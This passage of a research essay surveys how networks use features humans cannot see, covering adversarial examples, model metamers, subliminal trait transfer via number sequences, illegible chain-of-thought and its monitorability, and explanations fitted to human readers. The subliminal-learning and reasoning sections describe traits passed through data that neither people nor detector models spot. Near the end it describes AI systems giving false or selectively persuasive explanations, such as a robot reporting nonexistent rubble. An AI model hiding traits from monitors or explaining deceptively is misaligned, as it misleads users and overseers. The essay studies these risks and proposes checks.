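To test whether networks learn from such features, Ilyas and colleagues used a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each photograph, they chose a new label at random, altered the image slightly until a trained network gave it that label, and stored the two together. A person looking at the altered collection would see a dog labelled "ship" and a horse labelled "frog". They trained a new network on these photographs alone and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels.

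| Training photographs | Correct on normal photographs |
|---|---|
| Normal, with correct labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% |
| Altered, with each class always given the same new label | 43.7% |

Guessing would have given 10 percent. The last row is the most striking. If every dog in the training collection is labeled "cat", a learner who relies on visible shapes will call the test dogs cats. The network must therefore have learned from the faint patterns, which pointed to the correct classes.

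Different networks can also learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on photographs altered using another network. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the kinds that had learned most from the photographs. Because people can miss these shared patterns, similarity between networks is poor evidence that people will understand them.

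Later work qualifies this claim. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if faint patterns were as useful as natural features, networks trained by other methods should also learn well from them, and finds that they mostly do not. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. We can learn little about the material from a bug, because other learners may find nothing in it.

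The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues shows what people extract from the altered photographs without training, but leaves open what they could extract with practice. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gives some reason to think that people pick up part of the signal. Participants saw two slightly altered versions of a picture and were asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. They chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. The effect was small, and choosing between two pictures is much easier than naming the class of a single picture.

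Ilyas and colleagues conclude that while networks rely on features people can't see, we can't expect explanations that are both faithful and meaningful to people. That may be too strong. An engineer could truthfully tell a bank's staff that a model relies on a faint texture, show them the texture magnified, and report how often it is right. The staff would learn something useful, though they still couldn't see the texture in the original. The result does rule out describing such a network faithfully in terms of only visible features, such as ears and tails.

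### Pictures that only a network recognises

The yellow on a screen is a mixture of red and green light, but it can look the same as the pure yellow light of a street lamp. Such pairs are called metamers, which *MAME* defines as physically different inputs that a system processes as equivalent. They show which differences a system does not register. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers for networks and tested whether people could recognise them.

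Researchers began with a photograph, such as one of a dog, and recorded a network's activity at one stage of its processing. They then adjusted an image of random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activity at that stage. The resulting image, called a metamer, also had to receive the same classification from the network as the photograph. About twenty people in each experiment assigned the photographs and metamers to 16 categories.

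People could often recognise metamers matched at an early stage. Those matched at the latest stages mostly looked like noise, and people did little better at recognising them than the 1 in 16, or about 6 percent, expected from guessing. Networks trained to recognise spoken words gave similar results, with sounds that people could not make out. The problem persisted when networks were trained on more pictures, trained without labels, or trained to rely less on texture.

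The result depended on which network produced the metamers. For every image network tested, adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify adversarial examples correctly, made the metamers easier for people to recognise, though they were still harder to recognise than photographs. Resistance to adversarial examples does not fully explain the improvement. In one comparison, two networks were about equally resistant, but people recognised one network's metamers much more often than the other's.

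Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to other networks. How well the other networks recognised them was a good predictor of how well people did, and metamers that people could not recognise were usually unrecognisable to other networks too. Part of the gap between each network and people therefore comes from differences between inputs that only that network ignores. The faint textures that several networks share are a different kind of evidence.

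The network is limited in what it can extract, because once two pictures produce identical activity at one stage, no later stage can distinguish them, however different they look. The match in the experiment was close but only approximate. Training could change the network's weights, but that would make it a different receiver. The experiment shows only that people do not find a dog in the picture without training. They might learn to find one in a particular network's metamers, but they would probably have to learn again for the next network.

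Metamers also show a weakness in using natural photographs to explain a network. People who can accurately predict how part of the network responds to other photographs may not know that it responds just as strongly to certain patches of noise.

### Numbers that pass on a preference

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers and trained a second model, the student, on them. The student never saw the instruction, but after training it named the owl as its favourite animal much more often than before.

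Other students, serving as a control, trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) uses the same control and generates both sets of numbers from the same prompts. This control rules out the possibility that training on any set of numbers makes a model prefer owls.

In another control, Cloud and colleagues tested the receiver's role more directly by training students with a different base model (the model as it was before the experiment) on the same teacher's numbers. These students generally did not pick up the preference. It did pass between two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly began from the same weights. If the numbers had contained a hidden reference to owls that any capable model could read, students with a different base model should have picked it up too.

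A toy example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, both initially 0. The numbers it writes depend on a + b, and its liking for owls depends on a alone. The teacher comes to like owls when a rises to 1, and this also changes its numbers:

teacher: a = 1, b = 0, so a + b = 1

A student with the same starting weights now learns to produce a + b = 1. Standard training changes both weights equally, because both affect the numbers equally:

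student: a = 0.5, b = 0.5, so a + b = 1

The student learned only from numbers, but its liking for owls has risen from 0 to 0.5. If a student with a different base model stores its liking for owls in a third weight, c, it can copy the numbers perfectly without changing c. Cloud and colleagues proved more generally that if a student starts from the teacher's original weights, one sufficiently small step of training on the teacher's outputs cannot move it further from the teacher.

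The effect is fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied models whose weights are public. They used LoRA, which leaves a model's own weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added weights, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. The preference transferred best at intermediate ranks, which differed from animal to animal, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in models they trained through OpenAI's service, whose training method is not public, so it is unclear whether the same limits apply there.

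Even with the starting weights fixed, what a student appears to have learned also depends on the wording around the question. In one experiment, Nief and colleagues trained a student on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers, with an opening instruction that told the student it was ChatGPT. When they asked about animals with the same instruction, it answered "wolf" in 97.9 percent of cases. When the instruction named a different model, Qwen, it answered "wolf" in 0.9 percent.

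Testing a student only for the teacher's original preference can also miss related traits that the student picks up. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured many pairs of traits and found that training on a teacher's numbers often makes a student more likely to express a trait related to the teacher's.

Reading the numbers does not have the same effect as training on them. When Cloud and colleagues put the number sequences into a model's prompt as examples, without changing its weights, the preference did not appear. Language models asked to detect the trait from the numbers did not do so reliably, and a person who looks through the list will not find the preference for owls either. Receivers differ in what they extract, but the information may still be within reach. An analyst with a copy of the base model, which is the right receiver for this trait, could train it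 on the numbers and ask about its favourite animal.

### Reasoning that earns a reward

Some language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people seem able to read it directly. Early versions learned to do this from text that people had written. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A reward that depends only on the final answer does not favour reasoning that people can follow.

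DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported an early example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It rewarded a model called R1-Zero for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the required place. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. DeepSeek also found that the reasoning mixed languages and judged it hard to read, though it did not base that judgment on a measurement with readers. It started training the next model, R1, on readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. That reward slightly reduced performance. A person who knows both Chinese and English would presumably have had less trouble with R1-Zero's mixture than someone who knows only one of them.

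In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. As training went on, people with limited time became worse at judging whether its solutions were right. The problems were fairly simple, so the difficulty probably came from how the model wrote its solutions rather than from the mathematics.

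In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose examined 14 models that write out their reasoning, using a language model to rate how legible that reasoning was. Most of the models produced some illegible passages before giving a fully readable answer, and the passages were worse on harder questions. Claude models were the exception, so training a model to reason does not inevitably make its reasoning illegible.

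Jose also tested whether the models used the illegible passages. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, accuracy fell by 53 percent. This suggests that the models used the illegible parts, though removing parts of any text may confuse whoever has to continue it. When models answered the same question many times, their more legible attempts were no more or less accurate than the others. The models may therefore be able to reach the same answers in readable language, in which case further training could stop them from writing illegible passages.

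Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable result in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They separated legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) from coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the answer), since clear reasoning can still leave out the decisive step. They used a language model to rate both, and the models they tested generally scored high on each.

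These two studies could disagree because they used different models, questions and rating instructions. Both also used a language model in place of a human reader. As with descriptions of features, the model's broad knowledge may lead it to rate reasoning as legible when most people could not follow it. It might also give low ratings to unusual shorthand that a specialist would understand at once.

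Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested the same kinds of reasoning on language models and on people. They trained models on R1's original reasoning, on summaries of it, on explanations written afterwards, and on step-by-step solutions generated by an ordinary program. They then asked 100 people to rate how interpretable each kind was. The models trained on R1's original reasoning performed best, but people rated that reasoning the least interpretable.

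The participants gave ratings but weren't tested on what they had understood, and reading a text once is very different from training on thousands. With enough time, many of them could probably have worked through R1's reasoning, since most of it is in ordinary language. The study therefore shows that people and machines differ in what they can easily use, but not that the reasoning contains anything people could never extract. Still, on this evidence, a developer who chose reasoning by how much it helps a machine learn would have picked the version that people liked least.

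## Making a representation readable with and without a model of the receiver

A form that helps a machine may not help a person, so someone usually has to fit a representation to its reader. The method depends on what they know about the reader and whether they can ask the reader questions. Astronomers have written for readers they knew nothing about, computer scientists have adjusted representations until people used them well, and psychologists have put a theory of the reader into equations.

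### A message for an unknown reader

On 16 November 1974, the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico sent a message towards M13, a cluster of stars about 25,000 light years away. The astronomer Frank Drake composed it, mainly to demonstrate what the refurbished telescope could do. He could not describe whoever might receive it, and a reply would take about 50,000 years to arrive, so he could not find out from the receiver whether the message was readable.

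The message has 1,679 bits, and this number is the product of two primes:

1,679 = 23 × 73

The bits therefore fill a rectangle in only two ways, as 73 rows of 23 or 23 rows of 73. A 15-bit message works the same way, since 15 = 3 × 5. Suppose the bits are 111010010010010, and a reader draws a black square for each 1 and a white square for each 0.

| Five rows of three | Three rows of five |
|---|---|
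| ■■■ | ■■■□■ |
| □■□ | □□■□□ |
| □■□ | ■□□■□ |
| □■□ | |
| □■□ | |

The left-hand arrangement forms a T and the right-hand one forms nothing familiar, so a reader who tries both can guess which one the sender meant. The Arecibo picture appears when the bits are arranged in 73 rows of 23. The top rows show the numbers from one to ten in binary. The next rows show 1, 6, 7, 8 and 15, the atomic numbers of hydrogen, carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and phosphorus. The groups of numbers after that count the atoms of these five elements in the parts of DNA, so 7, 5, 0, 1, 0 stands for seven hydrogen atoms, five carbon atoms and one oxygen atom. Outlines of a person and of the telescope appear further down.

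Drake relied on facts that anyone able to build a radio telescope would probably know, rather than on a model of the reader. Hydrogen, for example, has one proton everywhere. But he also assumed that the reader would treat the number of bits as a clue, lay them out in rows, and take a flat outline to stand for a solid body. A one-bit error would also spoil the clue. A reader who missed a bit would have 1,678, which is 2 × 839, and a reader who picked up an extra one would have 1,680, which fits 38 different rectangles. The telescope sent the message only once, so there is no second copy to check. A reader could still look for the row length at which neighbouring rows resemble each other, but only after guessing that the message is a picture.

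The evidence on whether people can decode such messages is anecdotal. In 1961 Drake mailed an earlier message of 551 bits (19 × 29) to scientists who had discussed extraterrestrial life with him, and reportedly only the engineer Bernard Oliver decoded it. These readers had the same kind of eyes as Drake and much the same schooling, so we learn little about readers on another planet if they succeed, though a message they can't decode is probably too hard for anyone.

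### The arrow on the Pioneer plaque

The space probes Pioneer 10 and Pioneer 11, launched in 1972 and 1973, each carry a metal plaque for anyone who might find them. The plaque shows a man and a woman, and a line that runs from the third planet of the solar system past Jupiter to a small drawing of the probe. An arrowhead on the line shows the direction of travel.

In *The Visual Image* (1972), the art historian Ernst Gombrich objected that the arrow on the Pioneer plaque is a conventional sign, which would mean nothing to creatures who had never had anything like a bow and arrow. He added that the plaque's finders would need eyes sensitive to the same light as ours, and would have to know what people look like to make sense of the outlines. The child in Hochberg and Brooks's study could name drawings of objects without being taught to read pictures, but he had already seen the objects.

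The designers had removed some human conventions. Nobody on another planet could know the length of a metre, so they gave the woman's height as 8 units of about 21 centimetres, the wavelength of a radio signal that hydrogen emits:

8 × 21 = 168 centimetres

The designers noticed that the metre was a convention but apparently not that the arrow was. A designer who has no information about the reader falls back on her own habits, and she may not recognise them as habits. The oversight does little harm here, because the probe drawn at one end of the line gives the finder a second clue to the direction. Saying the same thing in two ways is a sensible precaution when a designer doesn't know which one the reader will understand.

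### Asking a doctor about each change

A designer who can ask the reader questions can assume less about them. *Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* (Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2020) describes a program that learns concepts from health records while a doctor accepts or rejects each change. Each record contained counts of 989 codes for diagnoses, prescriptions and procedures. The program groups some of these codes into a few concepts, such as insomnia and anxiety, and uses only those concepts to predict whether a patient with depression will receive a certain type of antipsychotic drug within a year of the first antidepressant.

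The doctor starts each concept with one code, and the program proposes others. It first finds the codes that would most improve its predictions, then proposes the one the doctor seems most likely to accept. It estimates this from earlier answers, assuming that a doctor who accepted one code will accept others that often appear in the same patients' records. The doctor can veto a code that would improve the predictions but change what the concept means. For example, adding "major depression" to the anxiety concept might improve the predictions, but the concept would no longer mean anxiety.

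Most of the tests used simulated doctors, who accepted any code on a list prepared for the concept. Lage and Doshi-Velez also tried the method on restaurant reviews, with words in place of codes. The table shows how accurately the finished concepts matched the prepared ones after ten proposals per concept.

| Version of the program | Restaurant reviews | Health records |
|---|---|---|
| Adds every proposal without asking | 0.759 | 0.634 |
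| Asks, and proposes whatever predicts best | 0.775 | 0.807 |
| Asks, and also estimates what the user will accept | 0.806 | 0.811 |

This comparison separates feedback from a model of the receiver, which few experiments do. With the health records, asking the user raised the score by 0.173, while estimating what the user would accept added only 0.004, which is within the variation between runs. With the reviews, asking alone added 0.016 and the estimate added 0.031. The estimate also reduced the number of questions needed per code. For the same number of proposals answered, the finished health concepts contained about 27 codes with the estimate and about 14 without it.

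Simulated doctors never hesitate, so Lage and Doshi-Velez also had one practising psychiatrist use the program. The psychiatrist described most decisions as "almost instantaneous because it fits a mental model". The harder decisions involved codes that often accompany a concept without belonging to it, such as type 2 diabetes for "overweight". The finished "overweight" concept included diabetes codes, so the program could count a slim patient with diabetes as overweight. The psychiatrist might remember accepting those codes, but a colleague who saw only the label would not know they were included.

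The concepts also made the predictions worse. The program was right on about 60 percent of the health records and 76 percent of the restaurants, compared with about 67 and 94 percent for a random forest, a standard method that people can't easily follow.

### Learning from people's decisions

Instead of asking people whether a representation makes sense, a program can measure how well they decide with it. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, trained representations this way. Let x be a case, y its true outcome, φ(x) the representation of the case, and h(φ(x)) the decision a person makes after seeing it. If ℓ is the cost of a wrong decision, the program looks for the φ that makes the total cost over all cases as low as possible:

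minimise Σ ℓ( y, h(φ(x)) )

Programs normally solve such problems by calculating how a small change in φ would change the loss. That requires a formula for h, and nobody has a formula for how a person decides. Hilgard and colleagues therefore trained a small network to imitate people's decisions. They used the network to improve the representation, showed the new version to people, retrained the network on their answers, and repeated the process.

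In their first experiment, each case was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O from the right direction. The program had to find a flat view that let people tell which letter it was. Twelve computer science students judged 15 clouds in each of five rounds. Their average accuracy rose from 68 percent in the first round to 91 percent in the last, when nine of the twelve reached 100 percent. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, though practice may still have helped. A machine could classify every cloud correctly from some views that people found unreadable, so those views did contain the necessary information.

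In the second experiment, paid online participants made about 6,000 decisions on whether to approve past loan applications. They saw the main facts of each application and the face of a computer-generated assistant, whose expression the program could vary in several ways.

| Condition | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 57.5% |
| Facts and the face, after six rounds of training | 69% |
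| A network deciding alone | 73% |

People who saw the face did almost as well as people who saw the network's estimate of how likely the applicant was to repay. The face also conveyed more than a yes or no, because accuracy fell when Hilgard and colleagues swapped faces between applications for which the imitation network predicted the same decision.

But they did not test whether participants could explain what a face meant. The program used the face's apparent age mainly to show how long the applicant had been employed, and it spread income over more than half of the facial features. Most expressions did not match any single concept a person could name, so the face lacked concept alignment. A loan officer could make better decisions with it and still be unable to explain a rejection to the applicant.

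A third experiment, with simulated doctors, showed how much can depend on what the receiver already knows. A patient's true risk was the sum of three numbers, for diabetes, heart disease, and the patient's wait before coming to hospital. Only the doctor knew the wait, so a program trained to predict risk by itself estimated it from income and race, which were related to it in the simulated data. Suppose a patient has diabetes (1), no heart disease (0), and a wait of 2, which the program estimates as 1.5.

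true risk: 1 + 0 + 2 = 3

program's prediction: 1 + 0 + 1.5 = 2.5

doctor adds the wait to the prediction: 2.5 + 2 = 4.5

The doctor has counted the wait twice. If the program leaves out income and race, it predicts 1, and the doctor adds 2 for the wait to get 3. For a doctor who never adds the wait, the original prediction of 2.5 is better. Training the program to fit a simulated doctor who always added the wait raised accuracy from 67.4 to 100 percent, while training it to fit one who never did left accuracy at 89.1 percent. Real doctors are less consistent, but the example shows that a representation can be best for one reader and harmful to another, even when both understand every number in it.

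### What a fitted representation contains

After training, an engineer can delete the imitation network and keep only the representation. In the experiment with the clouds, this leaves six numbers that fix a viewing direction. The numbers suit people's eyes, but they do not describe what people see or why they failed with other views. So the finished representation is shaped by its receivers without explicitly modeling them.

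The imitation network is a model of the receiver, since it describes in software how people respond, but it is a narrow one. It only has to be accurate for representations close to the current one, and Hilgard and colleagues had to retrain it whenever the representation changed. An engineer who inspected it would also learn little about why people decide as they do.

The researchers might have managed without a model of the receiver in the first experiment. A program could try 1,000 viewing directions and ask 15 questions about each, which would take 15,000 answers, compared with 75 from each student in the five rounds. The mapping from loan applications to faces has hundreds of adjustable numbers, so trying combinations at random would be hopeless. Here too, the model mainly helps by reducing the number of questions people have to answer.

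Neither the representation nor the imitation network helps much with a new kind of receiver. Hilgard and colleagues recruited only people in the United States for the loan experiment so that participants would have a common understanding of facial expressions. They also report that other researchers had earlier failed to train with paid online participants and used machine learning students and postdocs instead. A representation fitted to that group may not suit other people.

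### A theory of how people read a picture

To predict how new readers will respond, a designer needs an account of how people read. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, proposed one for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that most influenced a network's answer. Their theory assumes that people expect the network to give the same answer they would, and that they compare its map with the maps they would have drawn to justify each possible answer.

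Suppose a network must label a photograph either "toaster" or "quill". Let c be one of these labels, x the photograph and e the saliency map. The theory combines what people believe before they see the map with how well the map fits each label:

P(c | e, x) = P(e | c, x) × P(c | x) / (the same product, summed over both labels)

The fit P(e | c, x) falls exponentially as the map becomes less similar to the one people would draw. With s for the similarity, which runs from 0 to 1, the fit is proportional to

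exp( −λ(1 − s) ),

where λ sets how quickly it falls. For example, suppose people think at first that the network probably said "toaster", with a probability of 0.8. The map has a similarity of 0.3 to the one they would draw for a toaster and 0.8 to the one they would draw for a quill. If λ = 4:

toaster: 0.8 × exp(−4 × 0.7) ≈ 0.8 × 0.061 ≈ 0.049

quill: 0.2 × exp(−4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.2 × 0.449 ≈ 0.090

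probability of "quill": 0.090 / (0.090 + 0.049) ≈ 0.65

So the map changes their minds.

Yang and colleagues tested this on 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had misclassified. One group of 41 people guessed the network's answers from the photographs alone, and another group of 46 also saw the saliency maps. Other participants drew the regions they considered important for each label. Without maps, people expected the network to be right on 73 percent of the photographs, although it was right on only a third. The maps raised the share of correct guesses by about 14 percentage points when the network was wrong, but lowered it by about 3 points when the network was right, since a network can reach the right answer using an odd part of the picture.

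The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's guesses across the photographs. Some of this agreement comes from people's beliefs before they saw the maps. Yang and colleagues measured those beliefs on the same photographs, and the full theory predicted guesses significantly better than the beliefs alone. It also did better than versions that compared maps pixel by pixel or dropped the rule that fit falls steadily with dissimilarity.

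This is good evidence that an explicit model can predict how an average person reads one kind of explanation. The model does not yet save much work, because every new photograph needs new drawings from people, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method's use. Unlike with an imitation network, a critic can read the theory's assumptions and test them separately. For example, a radiologist who has worked with a network for years may no longer expect it to see as she does, and a critic can see which term in the theory would have to change.

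### Machines that keep track of their observer

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues applied a similar idea to robot planning. They gave a robot two descriptions of its task, its own and an estimate of what the person watching believes. An explanation corrects the person's beliefs so that the robot's plan looks like the best one. Suppose a rescue robot takes a nine-minute route when the person's map shows a five-minute route through a corridor. The robot may have two hundred facts about the building that the person lacks, but it only needs to report that rubble has blocked the corridor, because only that fact changes which route is best. Without an estimate of the person's map, it would have to report everything or guess which facts to report.

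A robot can also change its actions so that they need no explanation. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, considered an arm that reaches for one of two objects standing side by side. A person who knows which object the arm will take expects it to move in a straight line, but a person who doesn't know can tell sooner if the arm swings out to one side. Their experiments supported the prediction that moving as expected can conflict with revealing the goal early. The same movement can therefore suit one observer and not another, depending on what each already knows.

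*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), by Been Kim and others, proposes giving this job to language models. During a conversation, the model would build up a picture of what the user knows and misunderstands, and use it to decide what to explain next without waiting to be asked. The user would in turn come to understand the model better. The picture could be implicit, as when the model remembers that the user said she was unfamiliar with gravitational waves, or explicit, such as an organised record of what she says she understands or finds confusing.

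Such a record would be more detailed than any model of the receiver described so far, because it concerns one person and changes as she learns. Its weakness is that it relies on what she says. In Nimmo and colleagues' study of toxic comments, people's ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their test scores. If a language model treated "yes, I see" as evidence of understanding, its record of her would soon be wrong. The record could instead be based on her predictions of what the model would do in new cases, compared with what it does.

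### Persuasive explanations

The better a machine can predict what a person will conclude from an explanation, the more easily it can lead them to a chosen conclusion. Yang and colleagues' equations don't require the saliency map to show what the network used. To convince people that the network classified an image as a quill, a designer could highlight the region people would circle themselves, even if the network had relied on a different one, and the equations would correctly predict that people would believe it.

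The robot could mislead its observer in the same way. Chakraborti and Kambhampati, in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019), pointed out that model reconciliation can produce false explanations that meet every formal requirement of a good one. A robot that took the long route because of a fault could report rubble that isn't there, and the person would find the plan sensible.

This can happen without anyone intending it. Suppose a bank's program writes several explanations for each rejection and learns to send the one that applicants rate as clearest. If the true reason is a complicated interaction between postcode and length of employment, but applicants prefer to read that their income was too low, the program will learn to give income as the reason. Hilgard and colleagues warn of a related danger in their own method, that the designer's goals may differ from the user's. Whoever chooses the loss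 function ℓ in their formula decides which decisions count as good. With a different loss function, the same procedure could train a face that encourages people to take out expensive loans.

One safeguard is to check separately which statements are true of the bank's model, and then use the model of the reader only to choose the wording, order and level of detail. This prevents false statements but not selective ones, since the program could still mention only the reasons an applicant will accept without complaint. Another check is to have applicants predict new decisions. An applicant who believes her income was the problem will expect a higher income to change the result. If the bank's model still rejects her with a higher income, the explanation has failed, even if she found it clear.

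### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

All these methods change the representation. The alternative is to teach the receiver. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) using AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

Schut and colleagues looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that corresponded to plans lasting several moves. They kept only those that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another program, which lacked the concept, could learn from examples. This student program stood in for human grandmasters, although they acknowledge that teaching a program may be very different from teaching people.

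Four leading grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts each, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's moves and some of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The table gives the reported percentages as numbers of puzzles.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
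|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25 percent) to 24 (46 percent). If all the puzzles were equally hard, chance would typically shift the difference between the two rounds by about 9 percentage points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain a gain of 21 points.

However, the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier, and there was no control group. The grandmasters may also have learned something general about the test, such as that the right answer was often a quiet or unnatural-looking move. Schut and colleagues could have tested this by showing other grandmasters solutions to puzzles on unrelated concepts and then giving them the same final test. If those players had improved as much, the gain would not be due to the concepts.

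The players' comments are some evidence that they learned more than that. In one puzzle, a grandmaster made the natural move of developing a bishop to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's position, then retreated it to the same square. The grandmaster called this clever and explained what the weakness made possible. The same player solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four new ones after it. With another concept, a player found the right move before the lesson but chose a wrong one afterwards. The scores may also understate what the players learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one.

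Schut, Tomašev and colleagues conclude in the journal version of their study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), that teaching of this kind is possible at the highest human level. They chose grandmasters partly because such players were the most likely to grasp the concepts, so the choice rested on a rough model of the receiver. The lesson used examples without verbal explanation and relied on the players to see what the positions had in common. A club player might not see it, and a loan applicant has no time to study a dozen worked cases before she appeals.

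### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters had no name for what they learned, which makes it hard to discuss or pass on. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and machines need new words for the concepts they do not share. Existing words can mislead. If an engineer finds part of a network that responds to cheerful and gloomy reviews and labels it "sentiment", she will probably assume that it matches her own idea of sentiment, whereas a new word would remind her that it may not.

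Hewitt and colleagues also showed how to add such a word to a language model, which represents each word as a list of numbers. They added a list for the new word and left the rest of the model unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. They then collected pairs of answers, one better and one worse by some standard, and adjusted the new list until the word made the model favour the better ones.

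Two of their three tests taught the model a human concept. In one, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Someone who guesses at random has a good chance of finding it within ten guesses:

1 − (8/9)^10 ≈ 0.69

The model nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance of being right at least once in 100 guesses was only about 20 percent. When the prompt included a new word meaning "varied", the model tried many more numbers and that chance rose sharply.

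Only the third test concerned communication from machine to person. Hewitt and colleagues had a model score its own answers and trained a word to mean "good" by the model's standard. The model gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to answers requested as extremely good in this sense, and 3.2 to answers requested as the opposite. Reading the answers gave some idea of what the word meant. A "good" recipe for tiramisu was effusive, while the opposite request produced a refusal to give a recipe. But they did not test whether readers could use the word to predict which answers the model would prefer. They acknowledge that having a word for a concept is not the same as understanding it, and that new words do not make explanations faithful.

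They consider the objection that a longer description in ordinary words would do just as well as a new word, and reply that people could hardly talk about houses if they had to describe one each time. This is convincing for anyone who uses a concept often. But people have to learn a new word, and new names slowed them down in Lage and colleagues' experiments with rules about aliens. Suppose it takes ten minutes to learn a word that then saves 20 seconds each time. The time saved matches the time spent learning after 600/20 = 30 uses. An engineer who works with a model every day will reach 30 uses within a week or two, but an applicant who receives one letter from the bank never will.
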